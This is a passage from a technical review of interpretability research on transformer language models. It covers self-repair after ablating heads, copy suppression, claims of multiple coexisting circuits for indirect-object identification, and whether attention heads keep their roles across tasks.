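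The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the later layers' direct effects. That figure measures how regular the response was, not how much it repaired. Almost all of the response at this depth came from MLP blocks reducing their effect, so other attention layers hardly took over at all where the repair was most regular. Wang and colleagues had suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages robustness. The study weakens that explanation, because the Chinchilla model shows the effect even though it was trained without dropout.

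Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair by a subtraction:

repair = direct effect of the removed component − observed drop in the logit

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token, and removing it lowers that logit by 0.8. Later parts of the model have then repaired 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 of the loss, or 60 per cent. A drop of 2.0 would mean no repair, and a drop of 2.5 would mean a repair of −0.5, which Rushing and Nanda treat as damage to later components that relied on the head. The formula assumes that the output substituted for the head's has no direct effect on the logit, which is roughly true here because the substitute comes from unrelated text.

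They measured this on a million tokens in Pythia-1B and found similar results in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Many heads in the later layers show repair, which is partial on average, but the amount varies greatly between tokens. Two heads in Pythia-410M appear repaired on average, but on some tokens the repair is far smaller than the head's direct effect. On others it is larger than the direct effect, so the model does better without the head. For head 20.14 in the same model, the direct effect is often substantial but has no clear relation to the drop. A figure such as 60 per cent is therefore an average over a set of texts and may not hold for a particular sentence.

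### Different causes of the same repair

The subtraction gives the size of the change but not its cause. In the table below, which uses invented figures, the logit of "Mary" starts at 14.0, the mover contributes 2.0 of it directly, and removing the mover always lowers the logit by 0.8.

| What changes | Intact model | Mover removed |
|---|---|---|
| A backup starts to copy "Mary" | 2.0 from the mover + 0 from the backup + 12.0 from the rest = 14.0 | 1.2 from the backup + 12.0 = 13.2 |
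| A negative mover stops opposing "Mary" | 2.0 from the mover − 1.2 from the negative mover + 13.2 from the rest = 14.0 | 13.2 from the rest = 13.2 |
| Normalisation enlarges what remains | 2.0 from the mover + 12.0 from the rest = 14.0 | 12.0 × 1.1 = 13.2 |

The measured repair is 60 per cent in all three cases, but only a backup takes over the mover's job.

Rescaling happens because the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before computing the logits. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution counts for more. With S for the divisor before the ablation and S′ for the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda derive this formula for a head with nothing but normalisation after it:

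change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In the table, S/S′ is 1.1, which gives 0.1 × 14.0 − 1.1 × 2.0 = −0.8. Even a ratio of 1.02 can matter, since it widens a gap of 10 between two logits by 0.2.

The effect is easiest to isolate in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where a head's output passes through no further attention head or MLP block. Heads there still show repair, which can only come from the normalisation. Replacing one such head's output with zeros could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. To get a usable average, they kept only the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100 per cent. They present the result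 as a rough indication that the effect exists.

Individual neurons can also produce repair when they stop opposing a head. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP block offset at least a tenth of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined, so the repair does not come from a fixed group of neurons. Selecting the strongest repairers after the fact also exaggerates their importance, because many other neurons shift slightly in both directions and partly cancel each other out.

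### Copy suppression

The best-understood case of released opposition involves head 10.7, one of the negative movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Copy Suppression* what this head does on text in general. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again, because that word has just occurred. This prediction enters the head's query through the residual stream. The query matches the earlier "love", so the head attends to that word and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

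The weights support this account. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues formed a query from the direction that represents a prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys for all tokens. The best match was the token itself in 95.72 per cent of cases. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall most when the head attends to it. When they disabled everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained on ordinary text.

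Copy suppression produces repair without any spare mover. In the IOI sentence, the movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 responds by attending to "Mary" and lowering that name's logit. Removing the movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress. The head keeps the same role, but because its input has changed, it attends less to "Mary" and lowers the logit less.

By McDougall and colleagues' measure, the two negative movers account for 39 per cent of the repair by later heads in this task. Their paper is inconsistent about which movers were ablated, since the text refers to all three and a caption only to those in layer 9. If the caption is right, the remaining mover, 10.0, would count among the repairing heads. Release also can't fully explain why head 10.7 raises the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because ceasing to oppose "Mary" would only bring its contribution to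 zero. Perhaps the head then suppresses "John" more than "Mary", but the logit difference alone can't show whether it does this or has started to copy "Mary".

### Evidence for true backups

McDougall and colleagues also found that the backups work differently from the negative movers. When the movers copy a name, negative movers attend to it more and lower its logit, whereas backups attend to it less. Removing the movers therefore makes the backups attend to the name more and copy it, which supports the idea that a role can pass from one head to another.

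Rushing and Nanda add that the backups sometimes move names in ordinary text without any ablation. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the movers read, bypassing the layers between, the backups began to move names. Both groups seem to respond to the same condition and perform the same operation, and the backups seem to do less in IOI sentences because the movers come first. If so, the backups are movers, and "backup" describes their position in this task.

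It is less clear what suppresses the backups. The movers write a prediction of "Mary" into the stream, but when McDougall and colleagues removed the "Mary" direction from what reached the backups' queries, most backups hardly changed, so some other part of the movers' output must carry the signal.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) search for backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the movers. They rank the heads by how much the second effect exceeds the first. A backup should score high because the model depends on it more once the movers are gone, while a negative mover that only becomes inactive should score low because ablating it then changes little.

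When Gong and colleagues removed the three movers, a logit difference of 2.57 fell by 0.28, or 11 per cent. Removing the movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone, as expected if each group covers for the other. With the movers removed, the method ranked a known backup above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to cause similar damage at similar depth, the method's success rate fell to about 40 per cent. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the movers in particular.

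The score is high partly because Wang and colleagues had also chosen the backups by their effect after the movers' removal, so the two measurements are similar. In a more telling experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the movers and held the newly selected heads at the outputs they produce in the intact model. The logit difference fell sharply. Rescaling can't account for that part of the repair, which requires the heads to change what they write. Gong and colleagues also tried the method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Adding the heads it selected completed a circuit better than adding the same number of random heads, but beating random heads is a much easier test than recovering documented backups. These experiments concern heads whose importance grows after an ablation, whereas *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds separate circuits coexisting in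 an intact model.

### Are backups switched on?

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to it causes a deficit that later disappears. They conclude that the result of an intervention depends on the rest of the system as well as on the part removed. The comparison with transformers is only partly helpful, because a finch recovers over time, while a transformer's weights stay fixed and any compensation happens within the same pass through the layers.

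Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is therefore present before anyone removes anything. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 52.7 and 56.6 per cent of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal by degrees and measured how much a later component supported the verdict at each setting. They fitted a straight line:

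contribution of the later component = own + γ × λ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons carry no information about true or false, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite verdict. "Own" is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the neurons. If γ is negative, the component is a *counterweight*, whose support for the verdict grows as the neurons' signal weakens. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat at first as λ fell, then rise.

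The lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance at settings left out of the fit, depending on the model. Of 81 later neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the candidates because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for a model as a whole. They also applied the method to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

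A straight line is good evidence against a switch, but it does not rule out a change in which head fills a role. If γ = −1.2 and own = 0, the component contributes −1.2 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone, like the negative mover in the table. If γ is the same but own = 1.2, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 1.2 when the signal is gone, like the backup. The slope is the same in both cases, so whether the component has taken over the role depends on the value of own. Ahmad and colleagues' description of self-repair as a semblance fits the negative mover better than the backup.

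They also find that rescaling explains at most 4.5 per cent of the response they examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is a share of later components' response and the second is a share of a removed head's direct effect. Swapping one natural value of a neuron for another also probably changes the length of the residual stream less than removing a whole head does. A regular response on a single true-or-false task doesn't overturn the finding that repair is erratic on ordinary text.

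*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both backups and released suppression in Pythia-410M. Retrieval heads fetch particular tokens from the text. As the researchers removed ten of them one at a time, the backups' contribution rose and copy suppression weakened, almost vanishing by the tenth removal. When the researchers instead left the retrieval heads running but cut their direct input to selected later heads, the backups showed almost none of that increase. So whatever prompts these backups must also reach them indirectly, which makes it harder to predict from a list of direct connections which head will take over.

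Nearly all this evidence concerns movers and other components that write directly to the output. Rushing and Nanda remark that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, and suggest that a model may need their work too constantly to divide it among several heads. But their measure of repair is based on a component's direct effect on the logits. A detector in the IOI circuit acts mainly through the inhibitors and has little direct effect, so another head could take over its role without the change showing up in this measure.

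## Can one behaviour run through several circuits at once?

A backup head takes over a role when the usual head is missing. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the undamaged GPT-2 small already contains many different circuits for the IOI task, each able to do the task without the others. If they are right, a researcher who publishes one circuit has picked it from a large set of equally good ones.

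Their evidence comes from automated searches, which treat the model as a graph. Each attention head and MLP block is a node, with an edge to every later node that takes its output as input. A head has separate edges into its query, key and value inputs, which brings the total for GPT-2 small to about 32,500. A search removes all but a few per cent of these edges.

### A search that penalises overlap

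Chen and colleagues started from DiscoGP, a search method that Yu and colleagues published in 2025. It gives every edge e an adjustable number l_e, which a sigmoid function σ turns into a probability of keeping that edge. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model's own weights alone. Once one run has produced a circuit R, the next run minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap(R)

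The fidelity term rewards right answers, and the sparsity term makes every kept edge costly. The completeness term rewards circuits whose removal ruins the model's performance. Chen and colleagues added the last term:

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) Σ_{e in R} σ(l_e)

This term sums the probabilities of keeping the edges already in R and divides by the total number of edges, so it penalises reusing an old edge. The λs set the weight of each term.

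To test a circuit, Chen and colleagues set the signal on every edge outside it to zero. This is harsher than the test Wang and colleagues used, which filled in average values. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that works in isolation a "sheaf". An answer counts as right if the circuit gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", whatever probabilities it gives to other words.

The search found two IOI circuits, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both got every sentence right. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that occur in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Without the penalty, two runs that differed only in random seed overlapped by 18.5 per cent. On eight other benchmarks covering grammar and Python documentation, the penalised pairs overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 per cent, and every circuit scored above 91 per cent.

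Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. This is slightly inaccurate for the IOI pair, since two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9 per cent. The overlap in components is much larger, at 64.2 per cent, but each circuit uses around 70 per cent of all components, and random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent. The two circuits differ mainly in how they connect the components, and much less in which components they use.

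### What the rival circuits have in common

In 20 runs with the penalty, the average circuit had about 930 edges and got 99.6 per cent of the sentences right. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which is 0.15 per cent of the 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Twenty runs without the penalty shared 20 edges out of 6,560, or 0.30 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

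These circuits have more in common than the number of shared edges suggests. If each run had picked 3 per cent of the edges at random, the chance of even one edge turning up in all 20 would be negligible. Chance therefore does not explain the 11 shared edges, which recurred even though the search was penalised for reusing them. When Chen and colleagues ran only those 11 edges, about 0.03 per cent of the model's total, and set everything else to zero, the model still got more than 90 per cent of the sentences right.

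A further result casts doubt on the independence of circuits A and B. When Chen and colleagues removed A from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The removal left 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, so if B were a separate route to the answer, the model should have kept working. Either B depends on some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the other edges left in the model drown out its signal. Chen and colleagues say that the rival circuits are all active in normal operation, but their experiments show only that each circuit can do the task in isolation.

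### Three edges through a negative mover

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 edges for the smallest subset that still worked. They found a circuit of three edges that gets 86.7 per cent of the sentences right. The first edge carries the input to the first MLP block, the second carries that block's output to the values of head 10.7, and the third carries the head's output to the logits.

Head 10.7 is one of the negative movers that Wang and colleagues described. It lowers the logit of a name it attends to, so it seems an odd component at the centre of a circuit that chooses the right name. The following explanation is an inference that Chen and colleagues do not test. The circuit has no edge into the head's query or keys. With zeros in their place, every position has the same key, so the head must spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so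 "John" gets twice as much attention, and the head lowers the logit of "John" twice as much as that of "Mary".

Suppose the sentence has 14 tokens and the head would lower a name's logit by 14 if it gave that name all its attention. With a weight of 1/14 on each token, the head lowers the logit of "Mary", which appears once, by 1 and that of "John", which appears twice, by 2, so "Mary" ranks above "John". The circuit pushes both names down without moving "Mary" towards the output or steering attention away from "John", and unrelated words might well rank above either name. A test that compares only the two names would not reveal this.

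If the explanation is right, the three edges should do no better than guessing when a second mention of "Mary" is added, because both names then occur twice. When Wang and colleagues tested such sentences, the whole model still preferred "Mary" in 76.6 per cent of them.

Chen and colleagues use the three-edge circuit to argue that no edge is indispensable. When they removed any one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. This is hard to interpret because the three edges lie in a row, so cutting one should already break the route. The paper does not explain the drop after the second cut, which must involve other routes through the model.

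They also forbade the search to use any of the three edges, and it then found no IOI circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy. It succeeded only when they divided the sentences by the order of the names and searched for a separate circuit for each order. But this division may make the task much easier, because the answer is always the first name in "Mary and John … John gave" and always the second in "John and Mary … John gave". A circuit that handles only one order could copy the name from a fixed position without detecting that any name occurs twice. These circuits are therefore weak evidence that IOI as a whole can be done without the three edges.

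### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. They treat a circuit's effect on the logits as a sum with one contribution per edge, and different sets of edges can have the same sum. If four edges contribute 1.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.5, the first pair and the last pair both add 3.0, although they share no edges. A large network has so many possible sets of edges that some of the sums should be nearly equal.

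The proof ignores normalisation and assumes that the model behaves linearly near its normal operation. It also assumes that the logit of the model's top answer exceeds every other logit by at least γ on every prompt, and that cutting the model down to a circuit changes no logit by more than δ, where δ is less than γ/2. Under these assumptions, two circuits whose edges hardly overlap and whose contributions agree to within δ both give the same answers as the full model. The top answer's logit can fall by at most δ and any other logit can rise by at most δ, so the lead is still at least γ − 2δ. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.4, the lead is at least 0.2.

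The theorem's premises already contain most of its conclusion. It assumes that a matching pair of circuits exists and that neither circuit changes the logits much. A separate counting argument is meant to show that such a pair exists. It divides the space of possible sums into small cells, so if there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell. Under a stronger version of this condition, some such pair also has little overlap. But two circuits in the same cell are only guaranteed to resemble each other, and both could still differ from the full model.

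The condition is also hard to meet. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small would have 12 × 13 = 156 removable edges, and so at most 2^156 circuits. Each prompt at least doubles the number of cells in the argument. With 156 or more prompts, there are at least as many cells as circuits, and the argument no longer guarantees a match. The graph in the experiments has far more edges, so the condition might hold there, but Chen and colleagues do not check it. The theorem describes how rival circuits could arise, but the case that GPT-2 has them depends on the experiments.

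### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Circuits with different edges may still compute the answer in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this on a task where the required computation stays fixed. The input is five tokens, then a target token, then ten distractors, then the same five tokens again, and the model must produce the target. They drew the tokens from four bands, based on how often each token occurs in the Pythia models' training text, and added a control condition that mixes the bands. For each of five models, they ran a circuit search three times in each of the five conditions, with fresh sequences each time, which gave 75 circuits.

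The search method was ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It replaces each edge's signal in turn with the signal from an altered sequence, and removes the edge if the output probabilities hardly change. Here the altered sequence had random tokens where the five tokens should have repeated.

In Pythia-1.4B, running the search again on new tokens from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as switching to another band. Two circuits from the same band overlap by 38.5 per cent on average, and two from different bands by 36.6 per cent. Other results suggest some specialisation. The circuits for the rarest band keep 3.2 per cent of all edges, compared with 2.5 per cent for the most common band. Circuits from the two rarer bands get 92.1 per cent accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands get only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones.

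Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences matter by taking the edges that all five conditions share, adding edges specific to one band, and measuring the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others, or 97 per cent as large. The lowest such ratio was 81 per cent, in the smallest model. Edges specific to a rare-token circuit helped nearly as much with common tokens.

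The paper's description of this test is inconsistent with its results. It defines band-specific edges as those found in a single condition, and elsewhere reports that such edges add almost nothing. Yet in all five models, the gains in this test match the entire gap between the shared edges and the complete circuit. The researchers probably added everything in a band's circuit beyond the shared edges. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer well between bands, which still counts against specialisation, but it provides little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

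On their own, the edges common to all five conditions recover 71.4 per cent of the complete circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 13.7 per cent in the largest. But edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, the models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun nearer the verb differed in number from the subject. The edges common to most conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy, in all five models.

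Makou and colleagues also intervened on the models without using the circuits. They took the residual stream at the last position of a sequence in one band and inserted it into a run on a sequence from another. If the bands encode the answer in the same form, the model should output the target of the sequence that supplied the stream. It did so at least 94 per cent of the time in the four larger models, and swaps within a band gave almost identical figures. These results come from the layer where the swap worked best, which is late in every model (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). The stream probably holds a nearly finished answer by then, so the swap is better evidence that the bands share a format for the answer than that they compute it in the same way.

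A negative result like this could also mean that the tests are not sensitive enough to detect real differences. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads in the later layers harmed only copying, and removing MLP blocks there harmed only the memorised answers.

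On these six models, the same search and transfer tests detected the difference. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 78.9 per cent and were almost perfectly interchangeable. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21.1 per cent, and the extra edges from one rule did not help with the other. The methods can evidently distinguish copying with attention from recall with MLP blocks, but it is less certain that they would detect a subtler difference in a large pretrained model, such as that between two copying routes that select the token in different ways.

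### Why one study finds a core and the other does not

The two studies use different models and tasks, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much each choice of method contributed. Several of those choices affect the results in the same direction.

| | Chen and colleagues | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the search tries to preserve | the choice between two answers | the probabilities of all tokens |
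| What replaces a removed edge's signal | zero | its value on an altered sequence |
| Penalty on reusing edges | yes | no |
| Circuits a core edge must appear in | 20 of 20 runs | 3 of 5 conditions |
| How well that core works | over 90% of two-way choices right | closes at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit, above 70M |

The best evidence on how the search objective affects overlap comes from Edge Pruning, a method that Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024. Chen and colleagues ran it on IOI with two objectives and no penalty on overlap. The task loss rewards only the choice of the right name, while the KL divergence measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the whole vocabulary depart from the full model's. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.064 with the task loss and 0.340 with KL divergence. All the circuits shared 35 of 644 edges with the task loss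 and 226 of 787 with KL divergence.

A circuit found with the task loss only has to rank "Mary" above "John", so it can use any shortcut that separates them, perhaps even one that counts names. KL divergence requires the circuit to match every probability, which rules out more shortcuts. Average accuracy does not show this difference, because it was similar for both: 98.65 per cent with the task loss and 96.95 per cent with KL divergence. Makou and colleagues' search used KL divergence, so one would expect their circuits to resemble each other more.

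The kind of ablation also matters. ACDC examines the heads of a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled only this order. When they replaced removed signals with those from another prompt, the resulting circuits shared 174 of 608 edges, or 29 per cent. When they used zeros instead, the circuits shared 302 of 6,951 edges, or 4 per cent, and were on average six times as large. Signals from another prompt still carry what the two prompts have in common, such as the grammar of the sentence, so the circuit needs to carry only the difference. With zeros, the circuit must also supply this shared information, and there may be many ways of doing so.

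The penalty lowers the overlap between two circuits from 18.5 to 4.1 per cent. It matters less across 20 runs, whose circuits share almost no edges with or without it. An intersection can only shrink as more circuits are added, and one unusual run is enough to exclude an edge. Makou and colleagues' strict core fails in the same way in their largest model. Chen and colleagues do not report how well the edges shared by most of their circuits perform.

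The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that repeated searches return different edges, but that a small set of edges recurs and produces much of the behaviour. The strict core performs better in Chen and colleagues' study, scoring over 90 per cent, though on an easier test where guessing would score 50 per cent.

### Unstable searches and degenerate models

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits for one behaviour can differ. The search may be unstable and return different edges on each run. Several small circuits may be equally good, so that no search could identify a single best one. Or the model may contain several routes that work independently. They find direct support for instability and for equally good circuits, but say their results do not establish independent routes. To establish those, researchers would have to disable several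 circuits in a targeted way and see what still works.

Instability in the search alone accounts for much of the difference between the circuits found. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges recur in all three runs on the same band, yet the circuits perform equally well on each other's test sequences. Chen and colleagues found that EAP, which ranks edges by a gradient-based estimate, selects different edges when only the names in the IOI sentences change. Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

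Studies that report whole components can miss this variation. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the strict core's components, instead of only the selected edges, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A list of heads can therefore seem sufficient partly because keeping whole heads also keeps many connections that the search had rejected.

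Biologists use the term *degeneracy* for the third possibility, in which structurally different elements perform the same function. Edelman and Gally described it in 2001 as a widespread property of living systems, and distinguished it from redundancy, in which the spare elements are identical. In related work from 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crustaceans, and found that very different combinations of cell properties and connection strengths produced nearly the same rhythm. These were separate versions of the circuit, like copies of a model trained from different starting points. Chen and colleagues' claim concerns several circuits inside one network, so the simulations support it only indirectly.

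*Causal Head Gating* (2025) provides evidence at the level of whole heads. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trains the gates for a task while the model's weights stay fixed. It trains them once with pressure to stay open, which gives each head a value G⁺, and once with pressure to close, which gives G⁻. A head is "facilitating" if both values are high, "interfering" if both are low, and "irrelevant" if the gate follows the pressure. The irrelevance score is G⁺ × (1 − G⁻), so a head with G⁺ = 0.9 and G⁻ = 0.1 scores 0.81.

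*Causal Head Gating* reports that models in the Llama 3 family contain several sparse sub-circuits that are each sufficient for a task. It also finds that a head's class depends on which other heads are active. This makes it harder to interpret a high G⁻, which means that a head stays active under pressure to close. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), which uses the same three classes, treats such a head as necessary for the task. But if two groups of heads are each sufficient, training may keep one group and close the other, and the remaining heads would be necessary only once the alternatives were closed. The classes also describe only whether a head helps, not whether it is a mover, an inhibitor or a detector.

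### Whether rival circuits share roles

A list of edges that reproduces a behaviour is therefore one of many, and reproducing the behaviour does not establish it as the explanation. The circuits could still share a single chain of roles. Two circuits might both detect the repeated name, inhibit attention to it and move the other name, but through different connections. Alternatively, they might reach the same answer by different steps.

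Chen and colleagues provide little evidence on whether their circuits share roles. They find marked differences in how the circuits' edges are distributed over the layers, but they do not examine what the heads in each circuit attend to or write. The large overlap in components is compatible with shared roles, though a head that receives different inputs in two circuits may do different things in them. If the account of the three-edge circuit above is right, at least one IOI circuit works without the inhibitors and movers of the 2022 explanation. That circuit can be a real mechanism inside GPT-2 without being how the whole model normally finds the name.

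Makou and colleagues come closer. This kind of copying normally needs a previous-token head and an induction head, and both types are over-represented in the core that all conditions share. In Pythia-1.4B, that core includes all 25 heads with the textbook induction pattern. Judging by their weight matrices, these heads also read more strongly from previous-token heads in earlier layers than other heads in the same layers do.

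This is good evidence that circuits for rare and common tokens contain the same two roles, joined in the same order. However, it comes from attention patterns and weights, and the researchers did not test each role separately inside each circuit. Showing that two IOI circuits share a chain of roles would require running each circuit in isolation, reversing the signal from its detectors, and checking that its movers then attend to the wrong name, which neither study does.

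## Does a component keep its role when the prompt or the task changes?

GPT-2 Medium uses mostly the same heads to name an object's colour as to find an indirect object. Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits for these two tasks because both require the model to search the text for a match and copy one of several candidates. In the colour task, called Colored Objects, each prompt gives one solved example, lists three objects (such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter) and asks for the colour of one of them.

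They traced each circuit backwards from the logits by path patching and kept the most important 2 per cent of heads. The two circuits contain 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78 per cent) are in both. Most of the movers are the same. For example, heads 15.14 and 16.15 copy a name in one task and a colour in the other, and in both tasks, the more they attend to a word, the more they raise its logit. The detectors also carry over, and in Colored Objects they mark that the "pencil" in the question has occurred before.

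The circuits differ in which heads direct the movers. In IOI, three inhibitors (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) reduce the movers' attention to the repeated name, and a negative mover (19.1) lowers its logit. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads attend from the last token to the question and write information at the last token that directs the movers towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, close to what a random choice among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

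An overlap of 78 per cent would mean little if any two circuits overlapped that much. Merullo and colleagues also traced the circuit for a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only 3 of its 18 components belong to the IOI circuit, an overlap of about 7 per cent when counted in the same way as the 25 out of 32.

Later work on larger models gives less reason to think that shared components keep their roles across tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including IOI, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With one search method, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent on average, and disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With a second method,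 that gap was 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23 per cent, so the choice of method affected a circuit's contents more than the choice of task did. Most of the shared components were MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues left out of their main comparison. Even so, a shared component may be one that almost any task needs, so counting shared heads can't establish that they do the same job in both tasks.

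### Inhibitors without a useful signal

The inhibitors are not part of the Colored Objects circuit, but they are still active on the task. They attend to the three colours and to the answer of the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Their output slightly hurts performance, since the logit difference rose by 1 to 3 per cent when Merullo and colleagues replaced it with output from another prompt. The negative mover is closer to inactive. It gives most of its attention to the first token of the text and typically less than 5 per cent to the colours. Researchers often take such attention to the first token as a sign that a head is doing nothing.

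GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only about half the time. It has trouble choosing among the candidates, a step the inhibitors help with in IOI. To supply the signal that seemed to be missing, Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibitors and the negative mover to split their attention from the last token equally between the two wrong colours.

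| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| negative mover only | 78.1% |
| three inhibitors only | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

No correct answer became wrong. The experiment shows that the link between inhibitors and movers still works when the candidates are colours, but not how the model could have solved the task itself, because the researchers had to know the answer to run it. The result for the negative mover alone is weak evidence for the link, because that head directly lowers the logits of the two wrong colours. The change in the movers is better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 per cent on average, while their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The negative mover is in layer 19, so it could not have changed the attention of movers in layers 15 to 18.

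Merullo and colleagues suspect that the signal arrives too late for the inhibitors to use. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibitors are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may not have finished determining which object the question is about when the inhibitors run.

A head can behave differently on two tasks for several reasons. It may keep its role but receive different inputs, as the movers do when they copy colours instead of names. It may be idle because it receives no usable signal, as with the inhibitors here. Or it may do a different job, such as raising the logit of whatever it attends to on one task and lowering it on another, and only then would its old name be wrong. The heads' roles suggested what input the idle inhibitors lacked and led to a correct prediction of what would happen to the movers when the researchers supplied it. But the roles could not have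 shown in advance that the inhibitors would be idle, which Merullo and colleagues learned only by examining the new task.

Whether a role has changed can also depend on how narrowly one defines it. Merullo and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is" and found seven heads that attend to the country and raise the logit of the capital. Four of these are movers in the other two tasks. If a mover is defined as a head that copies the token it attends to, these four have changed their role, because they attend to "France" and promote "Paris". But their output depends on what early MLP blocks have added at the position of "France". If that includes information about Paris, the heads have kept their role under a broader definition, in which a mover moves whatever information is at the position it attends to.

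Reuse of heads seems to decline in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the IOI task and the ten with the largest on the colours task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of the heads on GPT-2 XL's IOI list play the same role on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. This preliminary analysis, which looked only at direct effects on the logits, suggests that different heads can play the same role in different tasks in a larger model. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports a partly similar result for heads that favour words already in the prompt. Searches on different kinds of factual relation return different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly include a shared subset that works across relations.

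### Two routes into head 9.9

A head's inputs can also differ between two sentences of the same task. Wang and colleagues averaged most of their IOI measurements over many sentences, which can hide such differences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, needs only one run of the model and is meant to explain why each head attends where it does.

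It starts from a head's query-key matrix. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, rewrites the score for attending from position i to position j as

score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

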